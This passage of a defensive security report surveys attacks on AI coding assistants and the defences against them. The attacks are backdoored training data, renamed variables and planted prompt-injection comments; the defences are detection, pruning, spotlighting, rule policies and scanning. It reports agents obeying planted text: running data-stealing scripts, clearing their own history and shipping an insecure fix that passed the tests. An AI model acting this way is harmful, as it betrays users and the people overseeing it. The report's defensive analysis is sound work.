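| Pythia, SSL protocol, one project | 99.7% / 44.5% | 100.0% / 17.8% |

In six of the eight tests, spectral signatures flagged a larger share of the clean files than of the poisoned ones, which is worse than picking files at random.

With the rates in the last row, the firm would discard about 14,200 clean files and all 160 poisoned ones. It might accept that, since public code is plentiful. With the rates in the first row, it would discard about 66,400 clean files and keep 32 poisoned ones. The poisoned share of the remaining files would rise slightly, from 0.20% to 0.24%. The firm wouldn't know which of these two outcomes had happened.

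Partial detection also helps less if an attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their share of the training data. An attacker who needs 250 poisoned documents to get through, and expects the filter to catch 80%, can plant 1,250.

Tests from 2025 gave broadly similar results. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* tested spectral signatures on poisoned data without an explicit trigger. The best F1 score was 0.34, for the model CodeT5+ with 20% of the data poisoned. Flagging every sample would have scored 0.33. The method also flagged about 10% of samples in unpoisoned data. The paper notes that real attacks succeed with less than 3% of the data poisoned, where detection should be harder.

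Some of the failures may come from poor settings. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that examining more than ten directions works better when little of the data is poisoned, and three or fewer when much of it is. A defender doesn't know the poisoning rate in advance, but since an attacker needs so few files, more than ten is the sensible guess.

### Finding trigger words by perplexity

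ONION, a method first developed for ordinary text, assumes that a trigger doesn't fit its surroundings. It deletes one token at a time and measures how far the perplexity falls:

*f*ᵢ = perplexity(*x*) − perplexity(*x* without token *i*)

A word is suspect if deleting it makes the rest of the text much more predictable. A defender can run this check on training data or on live requests, as with the perplexity filter tested against INSEC.

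ONION does badly on code. *Poisoned Source Code Detection in Code Models* (2025) measured its accuracy at between 41.9% and 54.0% across four attacks, about what random guessing would give if half the samples were poisoned. The paper's own detector did better. But two of the four attacks were the renaming methods MHM and ALERT, so the test partly measures whether ONION detects changed names. ONION should have trouble detecting ALERT's natural-looking names, and even more trouble with the triggers Schuster and colleagues used, which are ordinary lines of code.

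*Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025) also looks for unnatural code, but checks the data before training. Unlike spectral signatures and activation clustering, it doesn't require training a model on data that may be poisoned. CodeBreaker would be an interesting test for this check, since heavily disguised code may look unnatural even when a vulnerability scanner finds nothing.

### Fine-pruning

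A team that has only the finished model can try to repair it with fine-pruning. This method removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean data, because a backdoor may use them, and then trains the model further on clean data to recover lost accuracy. The team still won't know whether the model had a backdoor.

Schuster and colleagues pruned 80% of the units in the last layer. On the GPT-2 model trained on poisoned data, the weak encryption mode fell from 100% of top suggestions to 0%, and the obsolete protocol from 90.5% to 0.1%. Pythia kept more of its backdoor, with the obsolete protocol falling from 96.7% to 33.3% in the attack on single projects. The repair reduced ordinary accuracy by about 2 percentage points for GPT-2 and 7 for Pythia, whereas the data poisoning had barely reduced it. Every model a team repaired this way would lose accuracy, including clean ones.

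Aghakhani and colleagues got weaker results with lighter pruning. They removed 4% of the neurons in part of each layer and trained for ten more rounds. For one weakness, the attack success rate over ten suggestions fell from 55% to 25% for TrojanPuzzle and by 25 points for the other two attacks. The extra training, rather than the pruning, may explain most of this improvement. In an earlier experiment on the same weakness, they kept training on the poisoned data without pruning, for ten rounds in all, and TrojanPuzzle's success rate fell from 52.5% to 17.5%.

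The data used for the repair also has to be free of poisoned files. When Aghakhani and colleagues put ten poisoned files into the 10,000 used for the repair, three rounds of training didn't weaken any of the attacks. The firm's own older code would be a safer source than another download from GitHub.

### Searching a finished model for triggers

Some detectors search for a small input change that consistently makes a model give one particular wrong answer. For a classifier with two labels, a defender can run the search once for each label, and a suspiciously small change suggests a backdoor. Aghakhani and colleagues say these tools mainly suit classifiers and don't apply directly to models that generate text. A completion model can write almost anything, so the defender would have to guess the payload before searching for its trigger.

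Finding a trigger wouldn't prove that anyone had planted it, because INSEC's search finds comments that act as triggers in untampered models. A similar search on a suspect model would probably find one whether or not the model had a backdoor. Finding one would be stronger evidence of a backdoor if the same search found nothing comparable on a trusted model of the same design.

*MT4DP* (2025) checks for backdoors in code search models, which find code that matches a query. It uses metamorphic testing, which changes an input in a way that shouldn't affect the answer and checks whether the answer changes. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger, but code search is a much narrower task than writing code.

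If the firm buys a closed assistant, it can't inspect the training data or prune the weights, but it can still test what the assistant suggests. It could cut off its own files just before a security choice, request many completions, and compare the share that are insecure with the share from an unrelated model. A backdoor as strong as the one in the GPT-2 model would be obvious after a dozen requests. The files should keep their usual headers and imports, because an attack aimed at the firm would depend on that text. Repeating the test with the headers replaced would show whether the insecure suggestions depended on them.

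This test would miss a trigger that the firm never writes. But such a trigger does little harm by itself, because the attacker would also have to get it into the assistant's context through a dependency, a plug-in or a colleague's commit. Checking those routes would help against both this kind of backdoor and the attacks on untampered models.

The remaining check is to scan the model's suggestions for vulnerabilities. According to Yan and colleagues, this would catch the payloads of all the earlier attacks, but not CodeBreaker's. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that a backdoor needn't produce insecure code. A cloud company could poison a model so that it recommends the company's own libraries over a rival's, and a vulnerability scanner wouldn't flag those suggestions.

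## Choosing checks and placing them in order

A team can check for these attacks at five points: before code enters the project, while the assistant gathers context, when it sends the request, when it returns a suggestion, and before anyone merges the change. Early checks look for the altered text, which differs from attack to attack. XOXO, ShadowCode and INSEC all cause the assistant to suggest insecure code, so one late check for insecure code can cover all three.

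| Where | Checks | Attacks they could catch | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before code enters | Approved plug-ins, review of package updates and renamings | INSEC, ShadowCode, an odd-looking XOXO name | Slower updates, staff time |
| Gathering context | Folder limits, comment stripping, name normalisation, logs | ShadowCode, XOXO | Worse suggestions, storage |
| Sending the request | Comparing the request with the files, counting repeated lines | INSEC | A server between the editors and the vendor |
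| Receiving the suggestion | Quick static analysis | Some results of XOXO, ShadowCode and INSEC | False alarms |
| Before merging | Security tests, full static analysis, paired tests of the reviewer, voting or normalised names for a classifier | The same results, plus Flashboom, ITGen and some of CoTDeceptor | Writing the tests |

Reviewers see an XOXO attack twice, first as a harmless renaming and later as a colleague's insecure code, but only the insecure code contains a flaw they can find.

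### Before code enters the project

Controlling plug-ins takes little effort and stops worse threats than INSEC. Packages are harder to check because nobody reads thousands of files, but a team can check only what an update changes. This also reduces false alarms. A comment filter that wrongly flags 1% of clean comments raises about two false alarms on an update that adds 200 comments.

An assistant that reads GitHub issues takes in text from anyone with an account. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, searched about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments for hidden text addressed to AI systems. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items. More than half targeted a maintainer's own automated agents, and 34 of the 43 were still readable months later, some in issues maintainers had closed. Closing an issue doesn't delete its text, so a team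 has to edit or delete the item to remove the attack.

### Limiting and logging context

Limiting files by origin avoids having to guess which ones are malicious, as a list of forbidden files would require. The hotel-software firm could keep its patched packages out of the assistant's context for everyone except the few people who maintain them. That would block ShadowCode's easiest route into the firm, but it wouldn't block code that developers paste in. With less information about those packages, the assistant would probably make more mistakes when calling their functions.

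The same approach can't stop XOXO without excluding colleagues' code, which is the context a developer most wants the assistant to have. For a file that handles payments, a team might still limit the context to that file and the ones it imports. Fewer people can then influence a suggestion, but an attacker with access to one of those files can still attempt XOXO.

Stripping text works best where honest users lose little by it. All 43 attacks used HTML comments, which GitHub never displays in an issue. When Nakibly and Babo removed these comments, none of the attacks worked on any model they tested. But some projects use hidden comments to coordinate their own agents, and stripping removes those too. Comments in source code are visible and useful, so removing them harms honest users more, as the INSEC tests showed.

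To be useful after an incident, a context log should record each file's name and version, the lines sent, their order in the prompt, the model's version and settings, and its answer. Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle that Štorek and colleagues feared. If each request holds 30 kilobytes of text, 10,000 requests a day come to 300 megabytes, or about 75 gigabytes over 250 working days. The log will contain source code and perhaps passwords, so the firm has to protect it as carefully as the repository.

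### Marking untrusted text

A prompt is one string with no sign of who wrote each part. Marking is an attempt to fix this. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) tested three ways to show a model which part of its input comes from outside. In each case, they also told the model to ignore any instructions in that part.

- Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the outside text.
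- Datamarking puts a symbol throughout the text, usually in place of the spaces, so that "find the order" becomes "find^the^order".
- Encoding converts the text into another form, such as base64, which the model has to decode as it reads.

The spotlighting experiments used 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, the attack succeeded roughly half the time or more. A written warning barely helped. Delimiters halved the rate, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents instead, the rates were 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding. So the abstract's claim that spotlighting brings the success rate "below 2%" isn't true of every method and task.

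An attacker who learns the delimiters can type them into the planted text, so Hines and colleagues advise against using delimiters. They suggest choosing a new mark for every request. If the mark is five characters long, with 10 options for each character, an attacker has a one in 100,000 chance of guessing it.

Marking is harder with code. In Python, the spaces at the start of a line determine which block it belongs to, and datamarking would replace them. Hines and colleagues say datamarking may not work on code and suggest encoding instead. Base64 makes text a third longer, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did much worse at its ordinary tasks when it had to decode it. GPT-4 handled it well, but none of the tests involved writing code that had to fit the encoded text. A simple completion engine that receives only the code around the cursor may have nowhere to put the instructions that explain the marking.

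The assistant also has to add the marks while it can still trace each piece to its source. INSEC adds its comment later, inside what looks like the developer's own file, so marks on outside text wouldn't cover it.

### What followed spotlighting

Later methods try to build the separation of instructions from data into the model or the software around it. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) reviews several. One trains models to rank the operator's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything a tool returns. StruQ puts instructions and data in separate channels, which reduced attack success to under 2%, but only for unoptimised attacks. SecAlign trains a model to prefer answers that ignore planted instructions, which reduced attack success from 96% to 2%. CaMeL restricts what untrusted data can make an agent do, with provable protection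 on 77% of the tasks in a standard benchmark.

Detectors tend to miss far more attacks when the attacker adapts. Maloyan and Namiot list six detectors whose developers reported that fewer than 12% of attacks got through. When other researchers optimised attacks against these detectors, 78% to 93% got through. ShadowCode and INSEC both come from this kind of optimisation, so results from fixed attacks are a poor guide to how well a detector will catch them.

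A plain written rule now works much better than it did in 2023. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a short policy in the instructions to Beam, the company's open model. The policy tells the agent that whatever tools return is data and that only the user can set its task. Reflection tried it on 11 models with two sets of tasks. On the first set, attack success fell from 32.5% to 5.2% against GPT-OSS-120B and from 43.4% to 1.1% against Inkling 1T. Against Beam, it fell from 3.1% to 0.3%. Success at ordinary tasks changed by at most 7 points in either direction, and much of that is probably noise because each set had only 60 to 97 tasks.

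The attack was one fixed message made to look like it came from the user, and the attacker had no chance to adapt it to the policy. Still, the rule takes only a few lines of text, so a team that runs agents has little reason to leave it out.

### Scanning the suggestion

A static analyser can check a suggestion in two main ways, with pattern rules or with taint analysis. Pattern rules look for risky code, such as a call that selects a weak encryption mode. They are fast and can work on a fragment. Taint analysis follows text from where an outsider can enter it to where it could do harm, and reports a problem if nothing on the way makes it safe. It usually needs the surrounding program, so it works better as a check before merging than while a developer waits for a suggestion.

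In *Hidden in the Comments*, neither method caught even a third of the vulnerable completions. A rule that targets the relevant fault can also raise false alarms, as CodeQL's did when it flagged a correct URL check.

Even a much better check can raise more false alarms than true ones. Suppose the hotel-software firm's assistant makes 10,000 suggestions, of which an attack has poisoned 50. A check catches 90% of the poisoned suggestions and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It raises 0.9 × 50 = 45 true alarms and 0.02 × 9,950 = 199 false ones, so only 45 of 244 alarms, or 18%, are real.

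Now suppose the firm adds another check with the same rates, and the two make their mistakes independently.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Poisoned suggestions caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 45 of 50 | 199 | 18% |
| Both checks agree | 40.5 of 50 | 4 | 91% |
| Either check is enough | 49.5 of 50 | 394 | 11% |

Requiring both checks to agree nearly eliminates the false alarms but misses about five more attacks. It also takes little extra computation, because the slower check runs only on the 244 suggestions that the faster one flagged. Accepting an alarm from either check makes sense for the few files where a miss would be disastrous.

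Real checks are rarely independent, because they tend to miss the same subtle faults. If the pattern scanner, the taint analysis and the language-model judge in *Hidden in the Comments* had been independent, their separate catch rates would have combined to 84.5%:

1 − (1 − 0.214)(1 − 0.321)(1 − 0.710) = 0.845

The actual figure was 78.4%. Two scanners that share a set of rules would overlap far more than these three did.

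Unlike a filter on the input, a check on the suggested code can also catch insecure code that an assistant writes without any attacker. Suppose another 500 of the 10,000 suggestions are insecure by accident, and the check catches 90% of those too. It now raises 495 useful alarms and 189 false ones, so 72% of the alarms point to a fault worth fixing. A filter that looks for planted text raises no additional useful alarms, because accidental faults don't involve planted text.

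An input filter can produce mostly false positives. Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub activity for 3,721 phrases typical of prompt injection. After they removed text from review tools and repository owners, 123 matches remained, of which 116 were false positives. Many came from people discussing prompt injection or testing their defences against it.

### Running security tests beside functional tests

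Functional tests check that code does its job, but security tests are needed to check that it does nothing else. Suppose the firm's software should send guests to a payment page only if the address belongs to hotel.example. The functional tests check that it accepts hotel.example and pay.hotel.example. A function that only checks whether an address ends in "hotel.example" passes both tests, but it also accepts fakehotel.example, which anyone could register. A security test that checks whether the function rejects that address would find the fault. GPT 4.1 made this mistake after an XOXO renaming.

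Teams that rely on functional tests alone let through insecure code that passes them. In one evaluation in the Beam report, run by the security company Gray Swan, the model could use a fix from an internal forum that passed the tests but was insecure. It used the fix in 6 of 44 episodes.

To limit the work of writing security tests, a team can start with functions that handle logins, payments, uploaded files and database queries, and reuse the same hostile inputs for other functions of the same kind. A person should choose what the tests check before asking for the code. If the assistant writes both the code and the tests from the same altered context, it may leave the same gap in each, though no one has measured how often that happens.

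Running tests also means running code, which is itself risky. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Payload*, planted data-stealing scripts in copies of 20 real repositories and gave the coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, ordinary tasks there. When asked to run the tests, the agent mostly just ran them, and the theft succeeded in 45.5% of runs. The rate was 24.9% for installing the project, 14.8% for adding a feature and 8.6% for fixing a bug.

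Adding security rules to the agent's instructions made it warn the user more often but didn't clearly reduce the thefts, often because the warning came after the script had run. Zhu and colleagues counted a theft only when the secret reached an outside server, so a test environment with no network access would have prevented all of these thefts.

### How current agents handle planted text

The attack success rates of 50–80% reported for Claude Code, GitHub Copilot and Cursor have a weak source. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, attributes them to an evaluation by Maloyan and colleagues. But the study Chu cites is a review by Maloyan and Namiot, who state that they ran no experiments to replicate the results they collected. The nearest figure in their review is 41–84%, from tests with a tool called AIShellJack.

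*How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026) describes those tests. The researchers put instructions into a project's rule file, which tells an assistant how to behave in that project, then gave Cursor or Copilot a normal task and recorded the commands it ran. Assistants are meant to follow rule files, so this attack is easier than putting instructions in a comment deep inside a package. The tests also used product versions from 2025.

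*CARI* (2026) is a better guide to newer agents. It planted text that agents read while running and inspecting a program. The results varied widely with the attacker's goal. Agents collected IP addresses and cleared their own history every time, but Codex and Claude Code never added the attacker's login key to the machine.

| Test | What the attacker planted | Target | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
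| *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* | Instructions in a rule file | Cursor and Copilot, 2025 versions | 41–84% |
| *CARI* | Text met while running a program | Codex with GPT-5.4-mini | 61.3% |
| *CARI* | Text met while running a program | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 58.7% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Malicious scripts | Codex with GPT-5.4 | 8.6–45.5%, by task |
| Nakibly and Babo | 43 real attacks from GitHub | GPT-5.6 Luna | 19% |
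| Nakibly and Babo | The same 43 attacks | GPT-5.6 Terra and three Claude 5.5 models | 0% |
| Reflection | One fixed message posing as the user | Beam, without the policy | 3.1% and 3.6% |

The low rates at the bottom don't prove that newer models are safe. The attacks from GitHub were whatever people happened to post, and eleven of the 43 came from one account on one day. Each model gave only one response, using simulated tools, so an attack that needed several steps had little chance to play out. Some of the resistance was also just a failure to answer. Claude Opus 5.5 gave no answer to 22 of the 43 items, and in six cases it still gave none after the hidden text was removed. An outsider who can make a firm's issue-sorting agent stop answering has disrupted its work, even if the agent never obeys.

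Gray Swan also attacked Beam with an automated attacker that can make up to 200 attempts per scenario. Its injection test used 85 recorded sessions from coding and personal agents. Single attempts rarely worked, but the attacker eventually succeeded in most scenarios. Even if each attempt had only an independent 1% chance of working, at least one of 200 would work 87% of the time. A team should therefore ask a vendor for the share of scenarios that an attacker eventually broke, as well as the share of attempts that succeeded.

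### Why these results say little about XOXO

Every attack in the table is meant to make the agent do something the user didn't ask for, such as run a command or send a file. A model can resist by noticing that an instruction came from the wrong person, or the software can ask the user to approve the action. Neither defense applies to XOXO, because the context contains only names, with no instruction to notice, and the user gets the requested function with a check missing, so there is no extra action to approve.

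Chu argues that nearly all attacks through an agent's tools stem from tool output reaching the model with no label showing how far to trust it. This is persuasive for planted instructions, but even a perfect label wouldn't stop XOXO. It would mark a colleague's code as data, and the variable names already affect the model as data. Maloyan and Namiot include XOXO in their review and rate Claude Code's exposure to that class of attack as low, citing approval prompts and isolated tools, but neither changes how the model completes a function.

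The available figures also suggest that a model vulnerable to planted text isn't necessarily as vulnerable to renamed variables. *CARI*'s planted text had its intended effect on GPT-5.4-mini in 61.3% of runs, while the renaming attack by Chang and colleagues worked on the same model in 5.0% of completions. The experiments define success differently, so the size of the gap means little, but a team couldn't have predicted either number from the other and would need to test an assistant with renamed variables to learn how it responds to them.

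ShadowCode and INSEC fall in between. Removing or isolating their comments can help, but a model that has learned to refuse commands may not recognise that it should refuse such garbled text.

### What vendors have changed

In August 2025, Microsoft fixed a flaw in Copilot that let planted text turn on automatic approval, which let the assistant run commands without asking. According to Maloyan and Namiot, a user now has to turn that setting on deliberately. Reflection ships its policy on tool output in Mirror, the software that runs Beam. Nakibly and Babo found one platform that strips HTML comments before its agent reads a user's text.

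These changes deal with instructions and permissions. A team should check that its own products have equivalents, but none of these changes would alter a suggestion that XOXO had corrupted. GitHub's fix for the Copilot demonstration is the only reported vendor change aimed at XOXO.

### Where the hotel-software firm should start

The firm should first add security tests and static analysis at the merge for code that handles logins, payments and guest data. Those checks cover the results of three attacks and the assistant's ordinary mistakes, and the scanner can also catch what Flashboom hides from the reviewer. The firm should then add the plug-in list and the limit on patched packages, which take a day or two to set up and need little attention afterwards. A context log is worth adding before an incident, because nobody can create one later. Marking can wait unless the firm starts using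 agents that read issues or web pages. A filter that refuses unusual requests would disrupt the developers' work too much to be worth it.

The firm can also replace the invented 90% and 2% with its own measurements. It could add 50 known insecure snippets to a test branch, count how many the checks catch, and count the false alarms on a week of ordinary work. If the checks caught 45 of the 50, the true detection rate could still be from about 79% to 96%, and the test would cover only the kinds of fault among those snippets.
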